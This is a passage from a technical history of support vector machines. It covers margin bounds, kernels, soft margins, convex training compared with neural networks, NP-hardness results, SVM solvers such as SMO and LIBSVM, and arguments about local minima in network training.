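Much of this was almost thirty years old when the SVM appeared. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1964) described the generalised portrait method in *On a Class of Perceptrons*. The method looks for a direction along which the lowest-scoring member of a class scores as high as possible, while everything outside the class scores lower. They proved that the best direction is a combination of a few "extreme vectors" and can be computed from the scalar products of the training examples alone. They also drew a circuit that would settle into the solution.

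### Capacity without counting dimensions

A wide margin limits how many labellings are possible, however many pixels the images have. Suppose all examples lie within a ball of radius $R$ and the boundary must stay at least $\gamma$ away from each of them. Burges works out the case of a plane with $R = 1$. If the required margin is at most 3/4, lines can still shatter three points, but between 3/4 and 1 they can shatter only two, and from 1 upwards only one. In $d$ dimensions the general result is

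$$h \le \min\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2},\, d\right) + 1,$$

with $R^2/\gamma^2$ rounded up to a whole number.

The dimension can drop out of the formula because the radius and margin alone limit how many points can be shattered. Suppose flat boundaries with margin $\gamma$ shatter an even number $m$ of points, and the ball is centred on the origin. For any labelling with equal numbers of pluses and minuses, there is a unit vector $u$ and a number $b$ such that $y_i(u \cdot x_i + b) \ge \gamma$ for every point. Adding these $m$ inequalities cancels $b$ and shows that the vector $\sum_i y_i x_i$ has length at least $m\gamma$. If the labelling is chosen at random from those with equal numbers of pluses and minuses, the terms of this sum largely cancel, and its squared length is on average at most $m^2R^2/(m-1)$. At least one such labelling gives a squared length no greater than the average,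 so $m^2\gamma^2 \le m^2R^2/(m-1)$, which gives $m \le R^2/\gamma^2 + 1$.

For images of 20 by 20 pixels, requiring a margin of at least a fifth of the radius lowers the limit from 401 to 26, and it would still be 26 with four million pixels. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, accordingly presented the SVM as a form of structural risk minimisation that keeps the training error at zero and reduces the capacity term. (The inequality requires a margin fixed in advance, whereas an SVM's margin depends on the data, so it does not directly give a guarantee.)

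The support vectors provide another estimate of future errors. Remove one example from the training set, train on the rest, and test the classifier on the example left out. If that example was not a support vector, the boundary stays the same and the answer is right. At worst, every support vector becomes an error when its turn comes. Averaged over training sets, this gives

$$E[\text{error rate after } n-1 \text{ examples}] \le \frac{E[\text{number of support vectors}]}{n}.$$

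This bound also does not depend on the number of inputs. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) tightened it slightly by showing that a support vector can become an error only if it is linearly independent of the others.

Cortes and Vapnik trained an SVM to tell nines from the other digits and got 2,765 support vectors from 60,000 examples. That ratio suggests an error rate of at most 4.6%, and the classifier misclassified 63 of 10,000 test digits, or 0.63%. Because the theorem is about averages, the count from one training set only estimates the bound and doesn't guarantee that classifier's error rate. Burges called the bound elegant but had "yet to find a use" for it, because the error often rose while the number of support vectors fell.

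### Drawing curved boundaries

A flat boundary in the space of pixel values is too crude for classifying handwriting. An old remedy is to compute additional features from the pixels, such as the products of pairs of pixel values, and draw a flat boundary in the space of these features. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of features for an input $x$. A boundary that is flat in terms of $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ can be an ellipse or a hyperbola in terms of the pixel values $x_1$ and $x_2$.

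Cortes and Vapnik saw two difficulties with this. With so many features, a boundary that separates the training examples may generalise badly, and a computer cannot work with that many coordinates. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, there are 183,181,376 different products of four pixel values. The margin helps with generalisation because $R^2/\gamma^2$ does not depend on the number of features, although $R$ and $\gamma$ must now be measured in the feature space. The dual problem offers a way to avoid computing with the coordinates directly.

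In the dual, the examples appear only in the inner products $x_i \cdot x_j$. With features, these become $\Phi(x_i) \cdot \Phi(x_j)$, and for some choices of features there is a shortcut. For two inputs and $\Phi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$,

$$\Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(z) = x_1^2z_1^2 + 2x_1x_2z_1z_2 + x_2^2z_2^2 = (x \cdot z)^2.$$

One can therefore take the inner product of the original inputs and square it, without computing any features. For products of four pixels, the computer multiplies 256 pairs of numbers, adds the results and raises the sum to the fourth power, which replaces a sum of 183 million terms. The function $K(x,z) = \Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(z)$ is a kernel, and using it in place of the inner product is known as the kernel trick. Even the finished classifier does not need $w$ or $\Phi$:

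$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b.$$

A support vector machine classifies a new digit by comparing it with each support vector and taking a weighted vote. To recognise ten digits, Boser and colleagues trained ten such classifiers, each separating one digit from the rest.

The kernel $(x \cdot z + 1)^p$ gives a feature space containing all products of up to $p$ input variables. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x - z\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ equals 1 when $x$ and $z$ are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, and its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Another early choice, $\tanh(\kappa\, x \cdot z - \delta)$, makes $f$ a neural network with one hidden layer. Each support vector supplies the weights of one hidden unit, so training also determines the number of hidden units. But these weights are always copies of training examples, whereas backpropagation can set them to any values.

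When Cortes and Vapnik tested very large feature spaces on postal digits, there was no sign of overfitting from the extra features. Raising the degree of the polynomial kernel from 3 to 7 increased the number of features from about a million to about $10^{16}$. The average number of support vectors per classifier rose only from 148 to 190, and the test error of the ten classifiers together went from 4.4% to 4.3%.

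### Which functions are kernels

Not every measure of similarity is an inner product in some feature space. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method*, give the usual test. The function must be symmetric, and for any points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$ it must satisfy

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) \ge 0.$$

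Such functions are called positive definite, or more strictly positive semi-definite. Every inner product passes the test, because the sum is then the squared length of the vector $\sum_i c_i \Phi(x_i)$. Conversely, a theorem that James Mercer published in 1909 guarantees that a feature space exists for any well-behaved function that passes, so there is no need to construct one. Squared distance fails because, for two different points with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = -1$, the sum is $-2\|x_1 - x_2\|^2$, which is negative. If a function fails the test, the dual problem may have no maximum, although Burges notes that training can still work on particular datasets.

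The kernel trick is not limited to the SVM. Suppose one wants the $w$ that minimises some loss on the training examples plus a penalty that grows with $\|w\|$. Split $w$ into a combination of the vectors $\Phi(x_i)$ and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder has no effect on any $w \cdot \Phi(x_i)$, so removing it leaves the loss unchanged and makes $w$ shorter. The best $w$ therefore has no remainder, and the best function has the form

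$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i K(x_i, x).$$

This is the representer theorem, which Kimeldorf and Wahba proved in 1971. Even if the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, the search reduces to finding $n$ numbers, one for each training example. In general, all of them may be nonzero, but in an SVM most are zero because of the particular loss it uses.

### A worked example: exclusive or

The exclusive-or (XOR) problem is the standard example of a problem that no flat boundary can solve. The two inputs are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal. The four possible input pairs are the corners of a square, with each class on one diagonal, so no line can separate the classes.

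Take the kernel $K(x,z) = (x \cdot z + 1)^2$. For any corner with itself, $x \cdot z = 2$ and $K = 9$. For neighbouring corners $x \cdot z = 0$, and for opposite corners $x \cdot z = -2$, and $K$ is 1 in both cases. By symmetry one can try the same value $\alpha$ for all four multipliers, which satisfies $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. In the double sum of the dual, the four diagonal terms contribute 36, the four terms for two different corners of the same class contribute 4, and the eight terms for corners of different classes contribute $-8$. The dual objective is thus

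$$4\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 32\,\alpha^2 = 4\alpha - 16\alpha^2,$$

which is largest at $\alpha = 1/8$. The classifier is then

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{8}\big[(x_1 - x_2 + 1)^2 + (x_2 - x_1 + 1)^2 - (x_1 + x_2 + 1)^2 - (1 - x_1 - x_2)^2\big] = -x_1x_2,$$

with $b = 0$. (With the opposite labels it would be $+x_1x_2$.) It equals $+1$ or $-1$ at every corner, as the constraints require, which confirms that the guess of equal multipliers was right.

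The features behind this kernel are $(1,\ \sqrt{2}x_1,\ \sqrt{2}x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt{2}x_1x_2)$. The SVM puts all its weight on the last one, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for one class and $-\sqrt{2}$ for the other, so the boundary runs midway between them and the margin is $\sqrt{2}$. Meila (2023), in *Lecture V*, solves the same problem without a kernel by adding the product $x_1x_2$ to the inputs by hand. That is easy for someone who knows which product to add, but an image with 256 pixels has 32,640 pairs to choose from.

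Both bounds are exact here. In the feature space, the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron with $R^2 = 6$, so $R^2/\gamma^2 = 3$ and the capacity is at most four points. A boundary with this margin can shatter four points. All four points are support vectors, so the leave-one-out bound allows an error rate of 100%. An SVM retrained without the corner $(1,1)$ gives that corner a score of $+1/3$, which has the wrong sign. The same happens with each of the other corners, so the actual leave-one-out error rate is also 100%.

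### How the parts came together

Researchers at the same Moscow institute studied both margins and kernels in the 1960s. Chervonenkis (2013) recalls in *Early History of Support Vector Machines* that he and Vapnik began work on the generalised portrait in 1962. Their colleagues Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer developed the method of potential functions, in which a kernel determines how much each stored example influences the score of a new one. According to *Further Reading*, a set of notes on the history of the method, their 1964 paper introduced the geometric view of a kernel as an inner product in a feature space. The two groups published in the same volume of the journal *Automation and Remote Control*. Replacing the scalar products in the generalised portrait with a kernel would have been a small step, since the method needed only scalar products, but the two ideas did not appear together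 until 1992.

In *Data Mining History*, Isabelle Guyon recalls comparing neural networks with several kernel methods, including potential functions, during her doctoral work in Paris in 1989. She had also noticed an algorithm by Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard, two physicists nearby, for widening the margin. She then joined Bell Laboratories, where everybody was working on neural networks and her husband, Bernhard Boser, was building hardware for them. She shared an office with Vapnik, and they had "heated discussions" about which margin algorithm was better, hers or his from the 1960s.

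Boser and Guyon were about to move to Berkeley, and Boser spent their last three months at the laboratory implementing Vapnik's algorithm. The linear version had some success. Vapnik then suggested adding products of features, and Guyon proposed using the kernel from the potential function method instead. Vapnik resisted at first because the method's inventors had belonged to a competing team at his institute in the 1960s. Boser tried the kernel anyway, and it worked. Guyon dates the invention to 1991, and the three presented it at a workshop on learning theory in Pittsburgh in 1992.

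This is one participant's recollection from many years later, but it is consistent with the 1992 paper, which builds on the generalised portrait for the margin and cites Aizerman's group for the kernel. Boser and colleagues used the term "supporting patterns" in that paper, and Cortes and Vapnik introduced the name "support vector" in 1995.

### Allowing some mistakes

The 1992 algorithm had to separate every training example correctly. A single mislabelled digit could shift the boundary a long way or make separation impossible, in which case the dual objective grows without limit. Boser and colleagues used this sensitivity to clean the data. Meaningless or ambiguous images receive the largest multipliers, so a person can sort the images by multiplier, check those at the top and delete the bad ones. On the postal digits, this lowered the linear classifier's test error.

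Cortes and Vapnik removed the need for perfect separation. They gave each example a slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$, which measures how far it falls short of the margin, and charged for the total. In the version that became standard, the problem is

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where $w \cdot x_i$ becomes $w \cdot \Phi(x_i)$ if there is a kernel. An example with slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary. A misclassified one has slack above 1, so the total slack is never less than the number of training mistakes. One might prefer to minimise the number of mistakes itself, but Cortes and Vapnik point out that this is NP-complete, which puts it among the problems for which nobody has a fast general method. (Their own experiments charged for the square of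 the total slack, and the plain sum appears only in their appendix.) Slack variables were not new either: *Further Reading* traces them to work by Smith in the 1960s.

In the dual, the only change is an upper limit on each multiplier, $0 \le \alpha_i \le C$. In Burges's picture, no example can push on the sheet with a force greater than $C$, however badly placed it is. With the positive example at 1 and the negative one at 2, both forces were 2 before. Setting $C = 1$ limits each force to 1, so $w$ becomes $-1$ and the margin, defined as $1/\|w\|$, doubles from one half to 1. The boundary stays at 1.5, but both examples are now inside the margin, each with a slack of one half. Examples inside the margin or on the wrong side also count as support vectors, since they have positive multipliers.

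A large $C$ penalises violations heavily and gives the same result as the original method if the data are separable. Reducing $C$ widens the margin but allows more violations. Cortes and Vapnik expected that this could improve results on new data even where a perfect separation exists. No formula gives the right value for a particular dataset, so the user has to try several and compare them on held-out examples. The kernel has to be chosen the same way.

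For a given boundary, the smallest slack that satisfies the constraints is $\max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i))$, a quantity known as the hinge loss. It is zero once an example is on the correct side and outside the margin, and otherwise rises in a straight line: a score of 0.4 for a positive example costs 0.6, and a score of $-0.5$ costs 1.5. The squared error used in many neural networks, by contrast, charges 4 for a score of 3 when the target is 1, although the answer is right. Moguerza and Muñoz show that the soft-margin problem is the same as minimising

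$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big) + \mu \|w\|^2, \qquad \text{with } C = \frac{1}{2\mu n}.$$

The second term is the weight decay that Vapnik had tried on neural networks in 1991. The SVM differs from such a network mainly because the kernel fixes the features before training begins. Training adjusts only the weights of a linear classifier, which is a convex problem.

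## Why was convex training preferred to training a neural network?

An SVM's training problem is convex, and its supporters made this one of their main arguments for it. A function $f$ is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, for any $u$ and $v$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f\big((1-t)u + tv\big) \le (1-t)f(u) + t f(v).$$

Solving a convex problem means finding the lowest value of a convex function over a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

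In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose $u$ is a local minimum, so that no point within some small distance of it has a lower value, and suppose that some point $v$, possibly far away, has $f(v) < f(u)$. Then for every $t$ above 0,

$$f\big((1-t)u + tv\big) \le (1-t)f(u) + t f(v) < f(u).$$

If $t$ is small enough, the point on the left lies within the small distance of $u$ and has a lower value, which contradicts the assumption. So there is no such $v$, and the function has no poor valleys that could trap a procedure that only ever moves downhill.

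### A network with two weights

Adding a single hidden unit is enough to lose this property. LeCun, in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, a talk from 2007, took about the smallest multilayer network there is, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and the task of mapping 0.5 to 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.5. Without the squashing function, the output is $w_1w_2x$ and the total squared error is

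$$E(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The error is 0 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, it is 0.5, whereas a convex function would have to be 0 or lower there. The network still computes a straight line, and the problem is non-convex only because the two weights are multiplied together.

The same example shows why starting weights matter. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. This point is a saddle, because the error falls in the direction of $(1,1)$ and rises in the direction of $(1,-1)$. Training that starts exactly at $(1,-1)$ converges to the saddle, where the error is 0.5. Training that starts at $(0.01, 0.01)$ escapes, but with a learning rate of 0.1 (the number that multiplies the gradient to give each step) the weights need more than 40 steps to reach 0.5.

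Choosing a learning rate is also difficult. The network computes the same function with weights $(1, 1.1)$ as with $(10, 0.11)$, so the error is 0.005 at both points. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step from the first point lowers the error to 0.003, but one step from the second raises it to 0.4, and another step raises it to 33. A rate that is safe at one point can therefore be far too large at another, and the user cannot tell from the error alone whether the rate is safe at the current weights.

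People who trained real networks had to choose a learning rate and starting values for thousands of weights at once. In *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks* (1998), the physicists Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky wrote that training a multilayer network is usually a non-convex problem, that no algorithm is sure to find its minimum, and that the user must choose the network's parameters carefully to avoid overfitting. SVM training, by contrast, involves "only simple convex optimization".

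### What researchers gained

In 2002, supporters of kernel methods divided the field's history into three generations of learning machines. The linear methods of the 1960s had optimal algorithms but could draw only flat boundaries. The neural networks and decision trees of the 1980s could draw curved boundaries, but they depended on greedy searches and heavy tuning, and much research went into avoiding local minima. On this account, kernel methods could draw curved boundaries while keeping the theory and convenience of linear methods.

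Convex training was convenient partly because it gave the same answer on every run. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Training Support Vector Machines*, Campbell (2000) listed the lack of false local minima among the benefits of support vector machines, along with having few settings to adjust and no need to find an architecture by experiment. Strictly, only the weight vector $w$ is unique. If the training set contains the same example twice, the two copies can share their multiplier in any proportion without moving the boundary.

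The dual problem also lets a user check how good a solution is without trusting the program that produced it. Bottou and Lin explain in *Support Vector Machine Solvers* that any multipliers satisfying the dual constraints give a dual value no higher than the primal value of any boundary satisfying the primal constraints, and that the two values are equal at the solution. In the earlier example, with a positive example at 1 and a negative one at 2, multipliers of 1.9 each give a dual value of 1.995. The boundary with $w=-2.1$ and $b=3.15$ satisfies the constraints and has a primal value of 2.205. The best possible value must therefore lie between 1.995 and 2.205, and it is in fact 2. The difference between the dual and primal values is called the duality gap, and a gap near zero proves that no other solution is much better.

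A neural network has no comparable certificate of optimality unless its training error is zero, which must be the minimum because a squared error cannot be negative. A zero gradient does not prove that training has reached a minimum, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points such as the one at $(0,0)$.

Convexity also made the fitted model independent of the algorithm used to fit it, so, as Bottou and Lin point out, one can choose the algorithm by its computational requirements alone. They add in a footnote that defining a learning algorithm for a multilayer network "is a more difficult exercise". Anyone who knows the data, the kernel and $C$ can reproduce an SVM with different software, but reproducing a network also requires the starting weights, the learning rate, the order of the examples and the stopping point.

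### A proof that networks are hard to train

Some of the case against neural networks came from complexity theory. At NIPS in 1988, Blum and Rivest presented *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, which considered a network with $n$ binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs $+1$ or $-1$ according to whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights make the network label every example in a given list correctly is NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem.

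The proof translates a known NP-complete puzzle into training data. In the puzzle, called set splitting, one has a set of items and a list of groups of items, and must divide the items into two teams so that no group lies entirely within one team. The translation uses one input per item:

- The point with all inputs 0 is a positive example.
- For each item, the point with a single 1 at that item is a negative example.
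- For each group, the point with 1s at exactly its members is a positive example.

With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001, and the positive ones are 000, 110 and 011.

Each hidden unit corresponds to a flat boundary. Suppose the output is positive only if both hidden units are. Then at least one boundary must cut each negative point off from the origin, and one can assign each item to a team according to which boundary cuts off its point. If a whole group were in one team, a single boundary would cut off every member of the group. It would also cut off their sum, which is the group's own point, but that point must be positive. So weights that fit the data yield a valid division into teams, and any valid division also yields suitable weights. In the example, item 2 forms one team and items 1 and 3 the other. Six further examples on three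 extra inputs rule out the other ways the output unit could combine the hidden ones.

Blum and Rivest also cite Stephen Judd's earlier result that, for some less regular networks, the training problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. Kawaguchi wrote in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that theoretical worries of this kind "played a major role in shrinking the field".

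Blum and Rivest's theorem is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It concerns the worst case, so it shows only that some sets of examples are hard to fit, and these need not resemble handwriting. It also assumes units whose output jumps between two values, while backpropagation needs smooth units. Blum and Rivest left smooth units as an open problem, though they expected the result to carry over. In the 1990s, other researchers proved similar results for a continuous activation function made of straight pieces, but the fitting problem turned out to be trivial for certain S-shaped functions. The theorem also applies to a fixed network, and the same data may be easy to fit with a different network or a different encoding of the inputs.

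Blum and Rivest gave an example of this themselves. If the output unit computes the exclusive or of the two hidden units, training is again NP-complete (in a version where inputs can take three values). But a linear classifier can fit any data that such a network can fit, if it also receives all products of two inputs as features. This works because the hidden units disagree exactly when their weighted sums, measured from the thresholds, have opposite signs. The product of the sums is then negative, and it is a quadratic function of the inputs. Linear programming finds a suitable linear classifier quickly. The features are those of the polynomial kernel of degree 2, which Boser, Guyon and Vapnik used four years later. This larger family of classifiers is easier to search, but it has about $n^2/2$ weights instead of $2n$, so without a wide margin it needs more examples.

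### Making the solvers practical

A guarantee that a unique minimum exists is of little use if the computer runs out of memory before finding it. The SVM's dual is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem for which good general software existed by the 1990s. Packages such as LOQO use interior-point methods, which keep the search inside the permitted region by adding a penalty to the objective that grows without limit near the region's edge. They take a few steps towards the minimum of the combined function, reduce the penalty, and repeat until the penalty has almost no effect. This usually takes a modest number of rounds, but each round involves solving a system of equations with as many unknowns as there are training examples.

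Such software also requires the kernel value for every pair of examples to be in memory. Platt (1998), in *Sequential Minimal Optimization*, calculated that this table exceeds 128 megabytes when there are more than 4,000 examples. For the 60,000 digits of MNIST, it would need almost 29 gigabytes.

The first SVM programs dealt with this by chunking. They trained on a small subset, kept the support vectors, added examples that the resulting classifier got wrong or placed inside the margin, and trained again. This works because only the support vectors affect the solution. But the last round has to include all the support vectors, and noisy data can have thousands of them. In 1997 Osuna, Freund and Girosi proved that training could make progress in every round with a subset of fixed size, as long as the subset included at least one example that violated the conditions for a solution.

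Platt, at Microsoft Research, took this idea to its limit by changing only two multipliers at a time. Two is the minimum because the constraint $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$ fixes each multiplier once all the others are known. Each two-multiplier problem requires only finding the maximum of a parabola on a line segment, which can be done with a formula. His method, sequential minimal optimisation (SMO), starts with all multipliers at zero and works as follows.

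1. Find an example that violates its condition. An example with $\alpha_i = 0$ should have $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$, one with $\alpha_i = C$ should have $y_i f(x_i) \le 1$, and one in between should have exactly 1. Call it example 1.
2. Compute the errors $E_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ and choose as example 2 one whose error is as different as possible from $E_1$, since this promises a large step.
3. Move the second multiplier to the top of the parabola:
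$$\alpha_2^{\text{new}} = \alpha_2 + \frac{y_2(E_1 - E_2)}{K(x_1,x_1) + K(x_2,x_2) - 2K(x_1,x_2)}.$$
4. If this would take either multiplier below 0 or above $C$, stop at the limit. Then change $\alpha_1$ by the amount that restores the constraint.
5. Adjust $b$, and return to the first step until every example satisfies its condition to within about 0.001.

For the examples at 1 and 2, the classifier at first outputs 0 everywhere, so $E_1 = -1$ and $E_2 = 1$. The denominator is $1 + 4 - 4 = 1$, and the formula gives $\alpha_2 = 2$. The constraint makes $\alpha_1 = 2$ as well, and these values are the solution. With $C=1$, step 4 stops both multipliers at 1, which is also correct. A real problem needs many such steps, but each takes little computation, and the program needs no quadratic programming library.

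SVMlight, which Joachims (1998) described in *Making Large-Scale SVM Learning Practical*, changes a small group of multipliers in each round, choosing the group expected to give the steepest improvement. It stores recently used kernel values to avoid recomputing them. It also sets aside examples whose multipliers have stayed at 0 or $C$ for many rounds, and checks at the end that setting them aside was justified. Joachims found that demanding more accuracy than 0.001 lengthened training considerably without improving results on new data.

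In a second paper, *Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines*, Platt timed both programs against chunking on a 266 MHz Pentium II. The tasks were to predict from census forms whether a household earned more than $50,000, to decide whether a web page belonged to a category, and to tell the digit 8 from other digits.

| Task | Training examples | SMO (seconds) | SVMlight (seconds) | Chunking (seconds) |
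|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, linear | 11,221 | 14 | 218 | 20,711 |
| Income, Gaussian kernel | 11,221 | 442 | 285 | 11,911 |
| Web pages, linear | 49,749 | 340 | 3,981 | 17,165 |
| Digit 8, polynomial kernel | 60,000 | 19,388 | 38,452 | 33,109 |

The first row is the source of the often repeated claim that SMO is more than a thousand times faster. It owes much to a shortcut for linear SVMs, which need only one stored weight vector, and to inputs that are mostly zeros. On digits the gain over chunking was a factor of 1.7, and training one of the ten classifiers still took more than five hours. (The data filled most of the machine's memory, so none of the programs could store kernel values there, which hurt SVMlight most.)

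Platt thought that only a small group of researchers had so far used SVMs, partly because the training programs were slow and hard for an average engineer to write. Chang and Lin made SVMs more accessible still with *LIBSVM*, a simplification of SMO and SVMlight for "users from other fields" that gave up some speed for ease of use. Version 2.0 fit in a single file of about 1,000 lines. The package is still in use, and they released version 3.37 in December 2025.

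### Other convex methods

Researchers began to look for convex formulations of other tasks too. Logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the SVM, replaces the hinge loss with $\ln(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, which is also convex, and gives a probability for each class. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, predicts a number from many inputs and minimises

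$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The second term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the method also selects which inputs to use. Finding the best predictor with a given number of nonzero weights would mean searching through combinations of inputs, which is NP-hard in general. Using the sum of absolute values instead of the number of nonzero weights makes the problem convex.

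Conditional random fields, introduced in 2001, label whole sequences, for example by assigning a part of speech to every word in a sentence. They give each possible labelling a score that is linear in the weights and turn the scores into probabilities. If the training sentences are completely labelled, finding the weights that make those labels most probable is a convex problem. It requires summing over all possible labellings, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, but for a simple chain of words a recursive calculation does this quickly. If some training labels are missing, the problem is generally no longer convex.

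LeCun complained that by 2007 applications of machine learning seemed unable to get beyond logistic regression, SVMs and a family of probabilistic models that includes conditional random fields.

### An easier problem in place of the hard one

The comparison with neural networks was not quite fair. Blum and Rivest had shown that it is NP-hard to find network weights that give no training mistakes. A linear classifier can avoid all mistakes only if the data are linearly separable, and when they are not, minimising its mistakes is also NP-hard, as Cortes and Vapnik noted. The SVM avoids this difficulty by minimising the hinge loss, a surrogate (a convenient substitute) for the number of mistakes. Backpropagation also minimises a surrogate, usually the squared error. The SVM's advantage is that only its surrogate is convex in the weights.

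The substitute can lead to a bad answer. Suppose ten positive examples lie at 1, ten negative ones at −1 and a single stray negative one at 100. A boundary at 0 makes one mistake. But a linear SVM's penalty for the stray example grows linearly with its distance on the wrong side, and is 101 when $w = 1$ and $b = 0$. The lowest possible total penalty is 20, at $w = 0$ and $b = -1$, for any value of $C$. The duality gap certifies that the solver has found the global minimum, but this classifier calls everything negative and makes ten mistakes.

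With a rich kernel and enough data the problem largely goes away. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all examples at some point $x$ are positive. For a score $f$ between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss there is

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)(1+f) = 1 + (1-2p)f,$$

which is lowest at $f=1$ if $p$ is above one half and at $f=-1$ if it is below. These are also the answers that give the fewest mistakes. So if the family of functions is flexible enough to set the score separately at each point, minimising the hinge loss costs nothing in the long run. The example with the stray point goes wrong because a straight line has no such freedom. Another remedy is to cap the loss, so that no single example can cost more than a fixed amount, and give up convexity. LeCun cited a 2006 paper by Collobert, Bottou and Weston in which non-convex losses made SVMs both faster and more accurate.

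The kernel and $C$ also had to be chosen outside the convex problem. In *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, Hsu, Chang and Lin (2003) advise beginners to use a Gaussian kernel and try 11 values of $C$ with 10 values of the kernel's width. For each of the 110 pairs, the program splits the training data into, say, five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four. This requires solving 550 convex problems, and accuracy as a function of the two settings is not guaranteed to be free of local optima. More sophisticated search methods existed, but Hsu and colleagues admitted that people may not feel safe using a method that avoids an exhaustive search.

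"A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification" gives examples from users who had asked for help. On a biological dataset with 391 examples, LIBSVM's default settings gave 56.5% accuracy. Rescaling the inputs to a common range raised this to 78.5%, and searching for better settings raised it to 85.2%. The last figure is slightly inflated because the search picked the settings that did best on the same test. On a vehicle dataset, the same two steps raised accuracy from 2% to 12% and then to 88%, though on only 41 test examples. In every case the solver had found essentially the global minimum for the settings it was given. So SVM users had to tune too, but they had only two numbers to adjust and could leave the search to a script.

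### Are the local minima of a network bad?

Defenders of neural networks replied that local minima hardly matter in practice. LeCun argued that a large network has many local minima but that a great number are equivalent, so it makes no difference which one training finds. In his view, gradient descent is unreliable mainly when the network is just large enough for the task. He recommended making the network much larger than necessary and restraining it with a penalty on the weights, a lesson he credited to the SVM. He said that large networks then give very consistent results from run to run, but he gave no figures for this in the talk.

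Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, doesn't change the function a network computes. The network with 300 hidden units that read MNIST digits therefore has $300!$ copies of every solution, all with the same error. This symmetry makes the error non-convex for any network that benefits from having different hidden units. If the error were convex, averaging the weights of all the copies would give a network at least as good as each of them. But the hidden units in that network would all be identical, so it could do no more than a network with one hidden unit.

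Symmetry does not explain why minima that are not copies of each other should be equally good, but for linear networks this can be proved. In the two-weight example, the gradient is zero only at the saddle and where $w_1w_2=1$, where the error is also zero, so there are no poor local minima even though the problem is not convex. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that the same holds for linear networks with one hidden layer and squared error, under some conditions on the data and the layer sizes. Their result predates the SVM, but linear networks can only compute linear functions, so it did not cover the nonlinear networks used to recognise handwritten digits.

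Kawaguchi extended the proof to linear networks of any depth, under mild conditions on the data. Every local minimum is global, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. But with two or more hidden layers, some saddles are flat to second order. With three weights, for instance, the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2$ has neither slope nor curvature at the origin, so even measuring the curvature there doesn't show which direction reduces the error.

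For networks with nonlinear units, the theorems needed much stronger assumptions. Choromanska and colleagues argued in 2015 that in large networks poor local minima become exponentially rarer as their error rises. Kawaguchi pointed out that their simplifications remove the target labels from the loss, so the result is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Kawaguchi dropped most of these assumptions and proved that there are no poor local minima at all, but still assumed that each path from an input to an output is switched on at random with the same probability, and that whether it is on does not depend on the input or the weights. In an actual network, the function is nonlinear because which paths are on depends on the input. Averaging over random switches turns the network back into a linear one, to which the earlier theorem applies. Kawaguchi acknowledged that a gap between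 theory and practice remained.

The problem Blum and Rivest studied is hard because two hidden units may or may not be enough to fit the data. With one hidden unit for every negative example, it is easy to write down weights that fit, since a flat boundary can cut off any single corner of a cube. From 2018, several groups proved that gradient descent can also find weights that fit the data in networks with smooth or piecewise-linear units, provided that the starting weights are random, the steps are small, no two inputs are too similar, and the hidden layers are extremely wide. One early theorem required the number of hidden units to grow with the sixth power of the number of examples, which for MNIST means more than $10^{28}$ units. In these proofs the network is so wide that each weight barely moves from its starting value. As a result, the hidden units keep nearly the same features throughout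 training, and the network behaves almost exactly like a kernel method.

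## Did kernel methods win on the datasets of the time?

On most of the datasets researchers shared in the 1990s, SVMs matched or beat the best general-purpose methods. Neural networks designed for images performed as well as SVMs or better.

### Postal digits

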